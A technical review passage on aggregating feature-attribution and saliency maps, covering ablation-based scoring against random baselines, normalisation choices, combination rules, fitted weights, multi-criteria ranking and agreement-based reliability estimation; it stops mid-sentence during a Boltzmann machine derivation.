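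Removed pixels take the values of the maximum-entropy baseline. A map scores well if replacing the pixels it scores positively makes the network much less certain. Tan points out that no image can now contain less information than the fully replaced one, which is true by definition.

The guarantee applies only to that final image. The intermediate images mix pixels from the digit and the baseline, and may be as unlike the training data as a digit with patches blacked out. The test can also miss important pixels. If removing part of a 3 turns it into a convincing 8, the network stays about as confident as before, so the entropy hardly changes even though those pixels decided the prediction. A deletion test would detect the change because the probability of a 3 would fall sharply.

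### The score of a random map

An explainer that uses no information about the network should get no weight. Ablation scores do not ensure this, because removing random pixels also changes the network's output. Tan ran the entropy-based test on random maps, which shows how far above zero a useless map can score.

| Network | Random map | Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | Random as a share of Integrated Gradients |
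|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 0.010 | 0.272 | 4% |
| ResNet18, small colour photographs | 0.322 | 0.383 | 84% |

If these scores became weights, random noise would get almost no weight on the first network but about 84% as much as Integrated Gradients on the second. The hybrid explainer worked on digits and probably used an older ablation test, so its weights may not have been this bad. But tests other than the entropy-based one can also score noise too highly. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports an insertion test on 2,000 photographs in which random maps scored 0.233 on one network, higher than both occlusion (0.154) and the gradient multiplied by the input (0.194).

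The obvious correction is to subtract the random score, and Samek and colleagues reported their AOPC results relative to a random order in 2015. Subtraction can change the weights substantially. On ResNet18, Integrated Gradients scored 0.383 with a zero baseline and 0.451 with a Gaussian noise baseline. The raw scores would give the second version 1.2 times the weight of the first. After subtraction, the scores are 0.061 and 0.129, and the ratio is 2.1.

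Some explainers end up below zero because they score lower than random maps. On the convolutional network for digits, Deep Taylor decomposition scored 0.033, while random maps scored 0.054. It would need to be given a weight of zero for that network or removed from the pool. On the fully connected network, the same method scored 0.203, twenty times the random score.

Tan's tables also show how much the weights in a pool can shift between networks. They contain scores for 15 of the explainers in the pool, counting Integrated Gradients once, with its zero baseline. Eight of these are versions of LRP or DeepLIFT. If the raw scores were used as weights, these eight would hold 74% of the weight on the fully connected network and 55% on the convolutional one, compared with 53% in a plain average. The two versions of DeepLIFT have identical scores throughout, so they may be producing the same map,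 which would then be counted twice.

### Tests that pick different winners

An ablation test would have to assume something about what an attribution map means, even if the test had a perfect replacement value and a proper zero. Shanklin and colleagues demonstrate this with infidelity and two scores for the top-ranked features. Sufficiency is the drop in output when only those features remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed, so higher is better.

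Their example is a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For infidelity, the random change removes a single feature. The other two scores use each map's top two features.

| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
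| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each score ranks a different map first. The first map gives the exact effect of removing any single feature, yet it comes last on the other two scores. This is possible because the features interact. Removing the third feature alone lowers the model's output by 2, and removing the fourth alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19.

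Such interactions are a problem for any single ranking. Møller and colleagues observe that using one map per image means implicitly assuming that the best set of ten pixels is always contained in the best set of eleven, which they call arguably unrealistic for many real models.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation is supposed to describe. They do not conclude that one score is correct and the others are faulty. Their case study is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to list the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. A Shapley method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would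 list late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason.

An applicant looking for an error to correct would want to know the joint effect, while someone dividing up responsibility for the score might accept the Shapley version. Anyone who uses an ablation test to set weights also makes this choice, usually without discussing it. Scoring by comprehensiveness would give the three maps in the table weights of 0.29, 0.31 and 0.40, with the largest going to the map with the worst infidelity.

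### A comparison on breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared several ways of removing pixels on a medical task. Their model, a vision transformer, classified breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, with 57% accuracy on 116 test scans. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses "attention" to control how much each patch influences the others. They could therefore remove a patch by attention masking, which excludes it from the calculation altogether, as well as by painting it black, white or the darkest shade in the scan.

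The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights from all layers with gradients, and HiResCAM is a modified Grad-CAM.

| Map | Black | Darkest shade | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
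| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking depends on the type of removal. The same two explainers lead in every column, though, and when they swap places the differences are well within the margin of error. The gap between real and random maps changes far more. With black patches, Grad-CAM beats random maps by only 0.008, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beats random maps by 0.176.

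The likely reason is that "black" here was far darker than anything in the test scans, so covering any patch with it disrupted the model's predictions. Weights based on each explainer's lead over random maps would then depend on differences smaller than the margin of error. Attention masking avoids this by leaving the scan's brightness unchanged, but it works only on transformers, and Tan tested the hybrid explainer only on fully connected and convolutional networks.

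## Putting maps on one scale and combining them

Attribution maps need a common scale before averaging. Mahlau and Nolde (2022) give three examples of how much raw values can differ in *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*. RISE returns differences in probability, which lie between 0 and 1. PolyCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that uses several layers of the network, returns products of activations, which can be any positive number. SmoothGrad returns gradients, which are usually tiny. When they averaged seven explainers' maps without rescaling them, PolyCAM dominated the result.

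Ablation weights do not correct for differences in scale between maps, because a map with large enough values can dominate despite a small weight. Rescaling divides each map by some measure of its size, so choosing the measure also means choosing weights.

### Four ways to rescale a map

Let *A*ᵢ be a map's score for pixel *i*, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of all the scores in that map. The four common methods are min-max, z-score, L1 and L2 normalisation:

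$$A_i^{\text{min-max}} = \frac{A_i - \min(A)}{\max(A) - \min(A)} \qquad\qquad A_i^{z} = \frac{A_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$$A_i^{L1} = \frac{A_i}{\sum_j |A_j|} \qquad\qquad A_i^{L2} = \frac{A_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j A_j^2}}$$

Suppose three explainers score a new four-pixel image. The first returns probability differences, the second returns products of activations, and the third returns gradients. The lower rows of the table show the plain average of their scores, first without rescaling and then with each rescaling method.

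| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability differences | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Products of activations | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradients | 0.004 | 0.003 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| Average, no rescaling | 3.60 | 13.50 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Average after min-max | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Average after z-score | 0.76 | 0.33 | −0.61 | −0.48 |
| Average after L1 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
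| Average after L2 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

Without rescaling, the activation map determines the result, since the other two maps together add less than 0.3 to any pixel. Two of the three explainers rank pixel 1 first. Averaging after min-max or z-score scaling also ranks pixel 1 first, but L1 or L2 scaling leaves pixel 2 first.

The methods differ because the first map is diffuse, with values that are all high and vary little. L1 divides them by their total, 2.6, which shrinks the gap between pixels 1 and 2 from 0.3 to 0.12. Min-max stretches the same gap to 1, the full width of the scale. It is hard to say which is right without knowing where the gap came from. L1 weakens a real signal if the gap reflects the network's behaviour, but if the gap is sampling noise, min-max amplifies it and gives a map in which the explainer found nothing as much influence as one with a clear pattern.

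A single extreme pixel can also distort the scale. In a 224-by-224 map whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, changing one pixel to 100 increases the divisor by 0.4% for L1, 26% for L2 and 84% for z-score. For min-max, the divisor becomes 100 times larger, so every other pixel falls in the bottom hundredth of the scale and contributes almost nothing to the average. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), which covers maps that predict where people look, similarly warns that normalisation can change how much outliers affect a map's score.

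### Signs and zeros

L1 and L2 normalisation only divide the scores in a map by its norm, so positive scores stay positive and zero stays zero. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a fairness measure for explanations, uses signed L1 normalisation before taking a weighted sum of explainers such as SHAP and LIME. However, even with these methods, an Integrated Gradients map no longer adds up to the change in the network's output after rescaling.

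Min-max and z-score also move the zero point. In the example, min-max turns the gradient map's −0.002 into 0 and would turn a score of 0 into 0.33. Z-score turns the first map's 0.5 into −1.34, so a pixel that supported the prediction now seems to count against it. Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek warn in *NormEnsembleXAI* (2024) that centring a map can change the meaning of its scores in this way.

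The shift does not change the order of the pixels in an average, weighted or not, because subtracting a constant from one map lowers every pixel of the average by the same amount. Deletion and insertion tests use only the order, so they cannot detect the damage to the signs. That damage would still mislead someone who reads the consensus map to find evidence against a prediction.

Another common step is to drop the signs. Before scoring maps, Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values and then apply min-max scaling, because gradient methods produce signed scores and class activation maps contain only positive ones. This makes the two kinds of map comparable, but a pixel with a strong negative attribution for "cabbage butterfly" then counts as much as one with an equally strong positive attribution.

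Removing signs can reverse a verdict on an explainer. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) discusses a test that scrambles the network's layers and checks whether the map changes. Integrated Gradients failed this test when researchers used absolute values and passed when they kept the signs. Binder and colleagues themselves normalise maps by their second moment, the average squared score. Dividing by the square root of this average is the same as L2 normalisation apart from a constant factor. It also keeps zero scores at zero, so they still mean that the pixel contributed nothing.

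### Which scale works best

Mahlau and Nolde compared all four methods by averaging their seven explainers on ImageNet photographs. Min-max gave the best insertion score, and L1 and L2 gave the best deletion scores. Z-score was close behind on both measures, and they recommend it as the best compromise.

The comparison may mostly reflect which explainers each scale favours, and that would account for the split between the two tests. According to the paper, min-max gives more influence to maps with many high values, such as those from Grad-CAM and RISE. Insertion rewards spread-out maps, so min-max should do well on it.

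Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues combined 12 explainers on the network ResNet-18 and tried three ways of rescaling their maps: z-score, division by the standard deviation without centring, and a "robust" z-score using the median and the interquartile range (the distance between the lower and upper quartiles). They calculated these statistics for each explainer over the whole set of images, whereas Mahlau and Nolde rescaled every map separately. With statistics shared across images, an explainer that produces a faint map for one image has little influence on that image's consensus map, while rescaling each map separately gives the explainer its usual influence.

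On an ablation test where lower is better, the average of the maps scored 0.023 both after z-scoring and after division by the standard deviation. After robust scaling it scored 0.061, worse than the individual explainers' average score of 0.051. The maps from robust scaling also changed the most when the input changed slightly. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues attribute this to the median and interquartile range not being smooth functions.

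Another possible reason is that an explainer whose maps are mostly close to zero has a tiny interquartile range, so dividing by it inflates the few large values until that explainer dominates the average. This would also explain why the combined maps were much more concentrated after robust scaling (sparseness of 0.728) than after z-scoring (0.462).

The choice of scale matters less when the maps have similar shapes. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) averaged explanations from many logistic regressions that distinguished tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. Each average used a single explainer, either LIME or SHAP. Bensmail then looked for the model whose top genes best matched those of the average. Scaling by L1, L2, the largest value or rank made no difference to the typical best match. In this study, how widely the scores were spread over the genes varied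 only modestly between models. The maps are not so similar in a pool that mixes Grad-CAM's smooth patches with the specks of a gradient map.

### Rules for combining the scores

Once the maps share a scale, a rule has to combine each pixel's scores into one number. Suppose five explainers score two pixels of the butterfly photograph. All five give a wing pixel a moderate score, but some give a leaf pixel a high score and others a low one.

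| | Wing pixel | Leaf pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Five scores | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Lower quartile | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Mean divided by (spread + 1) | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Mean minus half the spread | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Here "spread" is the standard deviation of the five scores for one pixel. The mean and the median rank the leaf pixel first, and the other three rules rank the wing pixel first. The median doesn't depend on how extreme a minority of the scores are, so it protects against one outlying map but gives the leaf pixel a higher score than the mean does. The lower quartile is high only when most explainers give the pixel a high score.

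The mean already penalises disagreement in sign, because positive and negative scores cancel. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), which averages explanations from three different models, lists this among the advantages of the mean, while Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues call it an undesirable loss of information. Publishing a second map of the spread would keep the mean's cautious scores and still show where the explanations disagree.

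Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, introduced division by the spread. If μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and spread of the scores for pixel *i*, the combined score is

$$C_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i + \delta}$$

The constant δ prevents division by numbers close to zero. It is ten times the average spread, a value chosen after trying one to a hundred times the average. With δ this large, the spread has little effect on the scores. A pixel with three times the average spread has its mean divided by 13 units, compared with 11 for a pixel with average spread, so its score is only 15% lower. The results were correspondingly close to those of a plain average. On a test that removes regions of the image, dividing by the spread scored 0.5 points higher than the plain average on one network (80.4 against 79.9), 0.1 higher on three others, and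 the same on the fifth.

Rieger and Hansen used only positive evidence in that test. On maps with negative values, such as z-scored ones, dividing the mean by the spread can raise a pixel's rank because the explainers disagree about it. If two pixels both have a mean of −1 and the explainers disagree more about the first, division moves the first closer to zero and ranks it above the second.

Subtracting a multiple of the spread avoids this:

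$$C_i = \mu_i - \lambda\,\sigma_i$$

Mahlau and Nolde took this rule from Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best settings of a system with few trials. The original rule adds the spread because uncertain options are worth exploring. Mahlau and Nolde subtract it because they consider a pixel most important when all the explainers agree that it is important.

### Seven explainers on photographs and traffic signs

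Mahlau and Nolde tested these rules on seven explainers: SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, PolyCAM, RISE, Expected Gradients (a combination of SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients) and iGOS++ (which searches for a small mask that covers the decisive pixels). They used a ResNet18 and 2,000 images each from ImageNet and a collection of German traffic signs. For the insertion and deletion tests, they replaced missing pixels with random noise. They z-scored every map, tuned the rules on ImageNet, and applied them to the traffic signs with the same settings.

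| Rule | ImageNet insertion (higher is better) | ImageNet deletion (lower is better) | Signs insertion | Signs deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3808 | 0.0296 | 0.6740 | 0.0667 |
| Mean minus half the spread | **0.3896** | 0.0298 | **0.6798** | **0.0657** |
| Division by the spread | 0.3819 | 0.0296 | 0.6739 | 0.0671 |
| Lower quartile | 0.3713 | **0.0295** | 0.6720 | 0.0675 |
| Expected improvement | 0.3397 | 0.0298 | 0.6681 | 0.0673 |
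| Probability of improvement | 0.3098 | 0.0304 | 0.6306 | 0.0817 |
| Contextual improvement | 0.2646 | 0.0324 | 0.5908 | 0.0827 |

The penalty on spread did best overall, but its advantage was small. On ImageNet, it raised the insertion score by 2.3% but made deletion slightly worse. The traffic sign results are better evidence, because the penalty beat the mean on both tests there without any tuning. Lower percentiles offered little, and no percentile from minimum to maximum beat the mean on ImageNet insertion.

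The last three rules in the table also come from Bayesian optimisation. Probability of improvement treats a pixel's scores as draws from a normal distribution and estimates the chance that the pixel beats a threshold:

$$C_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_{\max} - \varepsilon}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here μₘₐₓ is the highest mean of any pixel, ε moves the threshold, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Expected improvement estimates how far the pixel would exceed the threshold, and contextual improvement sets ε automatically.

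These rules tend to push most pixels towards zero and leave a few with high values. That ruins the order of the remaining pixels, which the insertion test needs, so the low test scores do not prove that the top pixels are wrong. Mahlau and Nolde note that such sparse maps are easier for people to read. They also tried averaging the first two rules over many values of ε, which improved the scores but did not beat the mean on any test. With a very negative ε, expected improvement becomes the mean plus a constant, and its scores approach those of the mean.

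On ImageNet, the plain average beat all seven of its member explainers on insertion. On deletion, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients and iGOS++ beat it, although they did much worse on insertion. Mahlau and Nolde conclude that the average is better overall than each member. That is fair if both tests matter, but someone who trusted only deletion would do better with Integrated Gradients alone. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues similarly found that some single explainer beat the combined maps on each of five kinds of measure, but which explainer did so varied between measures.

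A bigger pool did not always help either. Mahlau and Nolde started with the best explainer and added the others in order of performance. Insertion scores fell when they added the fourth, fifth and seventh, and deletion scores were best with only two explainers. The penalty on spread reduced these losses in larger pools, where more explainers contribute to the estimate of disagreement. They still recommend using every available explainer, because the losses were small and searching for the best subset is tedious.

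### Merging lists of top features

Averaging gives every pixel or feature an exact rank, even when the explainers disagree about the order. Pratama and Tseng (2026) encountered this problem in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* with a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They applied min-max scaling to SHAP and LIME scores, averaged them, and passed the top four features to a language model that wrote an explanation for the loan officer.

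SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently. They agreed on the order of 20 of the 28 possible pairs of shared features, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.43 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP. Pratama and Tseng conclude that the averaged order is an artefact of the normalisation and does not represent a consensus.

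They suggest merging the lists as sets when explainers agree on which features matter but not on their order. The intersection of the two top-ten lists would contain eight features and the union twelve, all with equal weight. This represents what the explainers agree on more accurately and needs no common scale. But it still requires a cut-off, and the lender could not use it to choose which four features to mention. It also omits the direction of each feature's effect. The SHAP score for income had its more common sign for only 53% of applicants, so income could have opposite effects for two people.

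Pratama and Tseng did not test their suggestion, but Bensmail compared a similar rule with averaging, again across models. In each simulated study, the rule kept the genes that ranked in the top 50 for at least 30% of 100 models. With LIME, it recovered 46% of the genes characteristic only of the most strongly regularised models (those with the heaviest penalty on large coefficients), while an averaged list of the same length recovered 36%. With a 70% threshold, neither list recovered any of them.

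Requiring strict agreement therefore discards whatever is specific to a minority of the pool, and a more varied pool can lose even more. Bensmail combined the logistic regressions with two other kinds of model at the 70% threshold, and the resulting list kept only 6 of 16 genes typical of the strongly regularised models. One of the added kinds had kept 13 on its own. In a pool of explainers, this loss would be a problem if the minority was right.

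For images, Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues (2023) mix the two approaches in *MetaCAM*. They apply min-max scaling to each class activation map, add the maps, keep the top few per cent of pixels and set the rest to zero. They call the result a consensus, but a pixel can be kept because a few maps score it very highly, even if the others do not.

Their method chooses the cut-off that gives the best score on an ablation test, and in one example, adding bad maps raised that score. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the combined map for "cat" scored 0.295. Adding a map of random noise raised the score to 0.314, and adding an explainer that wrongly highlighted the dog raised it to 0.393. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that bad maps force the method to keep only the pixels with the strongest agreement, and the best cut-off did fall from 19% of the pixels to 15% and 10%. But this is a single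 image, and the method picked the highest score from a new set of cut-offs each time the pool changed.

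## Choosing the weights: measured quality, agreement or outside evidence

*MESD* leaves it to the user to set or optimise the weights in the average. Tan took them from an ablation test. Other researchers have estimated them from the agreement between explainers, or tuned them on facts from outside the model, such as genes already linked to a disease.

### Fitting weights to a quality score

Tan scored each explainer separately, which ignores how their errors combine. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) score the combined map instead. For each prediction, they look for the non-negative weights, summing to 1, that give this map the best score. One of their scores is infidelity, the average squared error of a map's predictions of how far the output will fall when the input is perturbed.

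Suppose two changes to an image lower a network's output by 5 and 6, and explainers D, E and F predict these drops with varying accuracy.

| | First drop | Second drop | Mean squared error | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 5 | 6 | | |
| Explainer D | 7 | 7 | 2.5 | 2/7 |
| Explainer E | 6 | 8 | 2.5 | 2/7 |
| Explainer F | 3 | 4 | 4.0 | 3/7 |
| Combination | 5 | 6 | 0 | |

F has the worst score but gets the largest weight, because it underestimates both drops while D and E overestimate them. Weights based on separate scores would have given F the least influence.

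To find the best weights, let *e*ₖ(*I*) be the error of explainer *k* for a random change *I*. Because the weights add up to 1, the error of the combined map *C* is the weighted sum of its members' errors. Its infidelity is therefore

$$\mathrm{INFD}(C) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\Big(\sum_k w_k e_k(I)\Big)^2\Big] = \sum_k \sum_l w_k w_l M_{kl}, \qquad M_{kl} = \mathbb{E}_I\big[e_k(I)\,e_l(I)\big]$$

Each diagonal entry *M*ₖₖ is the infidelity of explainer *k*. The other entries are positive if two explainers tend to err in the same direction and negative if their errors tend to offset each other. In the example, the entry for D and E is 2, and the entry for D and F is −3. Minimising this sum over the allowed weights is a quadratic program, and standard software can find its global minimum.

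Finding the map with the lowest possible infidelity would require fitting a score for every pixel. Decker and colleagues consider only mixtures of existing maps, so with seven explainers they have seven weights to fit, and a small sample of altered images may be enough.

The same approach works for sensitivity, the average squared change in a map when slight random noise is added to the image. Minimising sensitivity alone is risky, because an explainer that returned the same map for every image would have a sensitivity of zero and could receive all the weight. By default, Decker and colleagues minimise the sum of infidelity and sensitivity, after putting the two on a common scale.

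### What the theorems guarantee

Decker and colleagues prove two theorems about scores of the form *Q*(*A*) = 𝔼‖*GA* − *t*‖². Here *G* is a random matrix that extracts some information from the map *A*, and *t* is the answer a good map should give. For infidelity, *G* adds up the map's scores for the changed pixels, and *t* is the actual drop in output. According to the improvement theorem,

$$Q(C) = \sum_k w_k\,Q(A_k) - \mathbb{E}_G\Big[\sum_k w_k\,\lVert G(A_k - C)\rVert^2\Big]$$

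The subtracted term measures disagreement between the members and cannot be negative. The combined map therefore scores at least as well as the weighted average of its members' scores, though it may still do worse than the best member. With optimally fitted weights, it cannot do worse than the best member on the samples used for fitting, because giving that member all the weight is one of the options.

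The formula does not quite hold for sensitivity, although Decker and colleagues include it in the same class of scores. For sensitivity, *t* is the explainer's own map of the noisy image, so it differs between explainers. If two explainers give different maps that never change, both have a sensitivity of zero, and so does their average, but the formula gives the average a negative score. The combined map still scores at least as well as the weighted average of its members' scores, because squaring is convex.

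The other theorem deals with the limited number of samples. If *ŵ* are the weights fitted to *m* samples for *K* explainers, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

$$Q(C_{\hat w}) - \min_{w} Q(C_w) \le c\,\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(16K/\delta)}{m}}$$

With a large enough sample, the fitted weights are unlikely to be much worse than the best possible ones. Quadrupling the sample size halves the bound on this gap, while going from 7 explainers to 14 raises the bound by only about 4%.

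However, the constant *c* in the proof is at least five times the upper limit on any explainer's squared error. With 7 explainers, 95% confidence and the 50 samples that Decker and colleagues used, the bound is nearly four times that limit or more. This guarantees nothing, because the gap between two average squared errors can't exceed the limit anyway. The bound only becomes informative above about 770 samples, so the case for using 50 rests on their experiments.

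### Results on photographs

For each network, Decker and colleagues explained 500 ImageNet photographs with seven explainers. For each photograph, they fitted the weights on 50 random changes and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured infidelity by blurring a random fifth of the image each time. The table shows the results for ResNet18, with the two best single explainers at the top.

| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) |
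|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 2.916 | 0.444 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.922 | 0.459 |
| Plain average | 2.928 | 0.444 |
| Average divided by spread | 2.945 | 0.442 |
| Weights fitted to sensitivity | 2.956 | 0.415 |
| Weights fitted to both | 2.729 | 0.458 |
| Weights fitted to infidelity | **2.595** | **0.481** |

Choosing weights to minimize infidelity reduced it by 11% compared with SmoothGrad. Across five networks, infidelity was 7% to 13% lower than with the best single explainer. The plain average did worse than the best single explainer on all five, slightly on some and clearly on others, so the gain came from the choice of weights.

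The advantage carried over to similar measures. In a test on ResNet18 with a different pool of explainers, Decker and colleagues fitted the weights with blurring but measured infidelity by setting pixels to zero. The fitted combination scored 2.82, compared with 3.14 for the best single explainer.

It did not carry over to ROAD, which removes the top-ranked pixels and records how far the network's output falls. Averaged over nine removal levels, the fall was 9.50 for weights fitted to infidelity, 9.57 for the plain average and 9.84 for VarGrad alone. Weights fitted to sensitivity did best, with a fall of 10.37, although sensitivity measures stability rather than faithfulness. This is probably because the two most stable explainers in the pool, Guided Backpropagation and VarGrad, also scored best on ROAD, so rewarding stability would have given them more weight. A good score on any of these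 measures may not mean that a map is closer to the truth.

The best weights varied widely from image to image. When Decker and colleagues fitted them to both measures, most explainers' weights covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1, and the explainers given the most weight differed between networks. This is evidence against giving each explainer one fixed weight, as Tan may have done. But some of the variation may have little effect on the maps, because moving weight between two explainers that give nearly identical maps hardly changes the combination. Decker and colleagues did not compare their method with a single set of fitted weights for all images, which would have shown how much fitting each image separately helps.

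Another of their experiments suggests that some of the variation is meaningful. They combined six versions of LIME, which differed in how they divided the picture into regions and how strongly they favoured explanations with few regions. The versions that favoured few regions got significantly more weight when the object filled less than a fifth of the picture than when it filled over three-fifths. This makes sense, since a small object occupies fewer regions.

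Fitting the weights also makes weak explainers less harmful, because their weights can drop to zero. In a test on 100 images, infidelity fell from 2.69 with two explainers to 2.43 with five and then levelled off. Mahlau and Nolde, who gave all explainers equal weight, had found that adding some explainers made the result worse.

The main drawback is the time it takes to fit the weights. On ResNet18, fitting to infidelity took 0.75 seconds per image, but fitting to sensitivity took 7.5 seconds because every explainer has to run again on every noisy copy. On the larger DenseNet121, fitting to sensitivity took 37 seconds.

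### Weighing several criteria

Adding two scores together requires deciding how much each one counts. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) uses methods from decision-making research to handle several criteria. It scores LIME, SHAP and Anchor on complexity, stability and faithfulness. Anchor explains a prediction by a rule, which the paper converts into feature scores.

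One of the methods, TOPSIS, imagines an ideal explainer with the best value on every criterion and a worst explainer with the poorest value on every criterion. If *d*⁺ is an explainer's distance from the ideal and *d*⁻ its distance from the worst, its weight is proportional to

$$\frac{d^-}{d^+ + d^-}$$

Each explainer then gives its top feature 1 point, its second ¼, its third 1/9 and so on, and the method adds up the weighted points.

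TOPSIS weights depend heavily on which explainers are in the pool. If a pool has only two explainers and one is better on every criterion, the better one gets a weight of 1 and the other gets 0, however small the difference. Adding a third explainer can change the weights of the first two, even if their explanations stay the same.

Chatterjee and colleagues explained a random forest's predictions on five datasets. The table shows average ranks, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), over ten cases from a German credit dataset.

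| Explanation | Complexity | Stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined (TOPSIS) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| LIME | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| SHAP | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The combination is a reasonable compromise here, but SHAP was slightly more faithful and much more stable. SHAP was also the most stable explainer on the other four datasets. Chatterjee and colleagues aimed mainly to avoid the worst result on any criterion, but on one of the other credit datasets, a combination weighted by a related method, EDAS, ranked last for faithfulness. With at most ten cases per dataset, none of the faithfulness differences on the credit data were statistically significant.

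### Estimating reliability from agreement

If no quality test is trustworthy, we might still be able to tell from the explainers' agreement which of them are reliable. The idea comes from medicine, where Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often observers made mistakes in patient records when the correct answers were not available. Their method alternates between estimating the correct answers from the observers' error rates and estimating the error rates from those answers.

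A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose three doctors answer yes or no for many patients, half of whom have the disease, and each doctor is equally accurate for sick and healthy patients. Let *a*ₖ be twice doctor *k*'s accuracy minus 1, so that 0 means guessing and 1 means always right. Let *r*ₖₗ be twice the rate at which doctors *k* and *l* agree, minus 1. If their errors are independent, *r*ₖₗ = *a*ₖ*a*ₗ, and therefore

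$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}}$$

Suppose doctors 1 and 2 agree on 74% of patients, doctors 1 and 3 on 66%, and doctors 2 and 3 on 62%. The three values of *r* are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so *a*₁ is 0.8 and doctor 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which doesn't require checking any answers, gives 80% for doctor 2 and 70% for doctor 3.

*A Deep Learning Approach to Unsupervised Ensemble Learning* (Shaham, Cheng and colleagues, 2016) sets out the conditions for this kind of recovery. There must be at least three raters, none may be guessing, and their errors must be independent once the true answer is fixed. Even then, the data fit equally well if every answer is reversed, so the method must also assume that the raters are right more often than wrong.

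Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015) warn in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* that high agreement no longer indicates accuracy when raters depend on one another. Suppose doctor 1 is still right 90% of the time, but doctor 3 now copies doctor 2, who is right only 60% of the time. Doctors 2 and 3 always agree with each other, and each agrees with doctor 1 on 58% of patients. The formula then estimates that doctor 1 is right 58% of the time and that the other two are always right.

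Recent work on language models that judge text has found the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the Dawid–Skene method did worse than a majority vote on one dataset, because it can misjudge error rates when judges are highly correlated. Choosing judges from different model families did not make them independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that such judges share training data and methods. Explainers have even more in common, since they all analyse the same network and many use the same gradients. Tan's two versions of DeepLIFT appear to be identical, in which case their agreement adds no evidence.

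### A Boltzmann machine for saliency maps

In *A Robust Unsupervised Ensemble of Feature-Based Explanations using Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Borisov, Meier and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to saliency maps. They assume that a true attribution exists, that a suitable combination of the available maps can produce it, and that the explainers' errors are independent given the truth. They train a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small network that learns patterns in its inputs without being given correct answers. Each explainer supplies one input, and a single hidden unit represents whether a pixel is important.

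If *x*ₖ is explainer *k*'s score for a pixel, the machine estimates the probability that the pixel is important as

$$P(h = 1 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k W_k x_k\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The machine learns the weights *W*ₖ and the constant *b* from the maps. Shaham and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no ratings, this machine is equivalent to the Dawid–Skene model. Let ψₖ be the probability that explainer *k* marks an important pixel and ηₖ the probability that it leaves an unimportant pixel unmarked. Their result implies that

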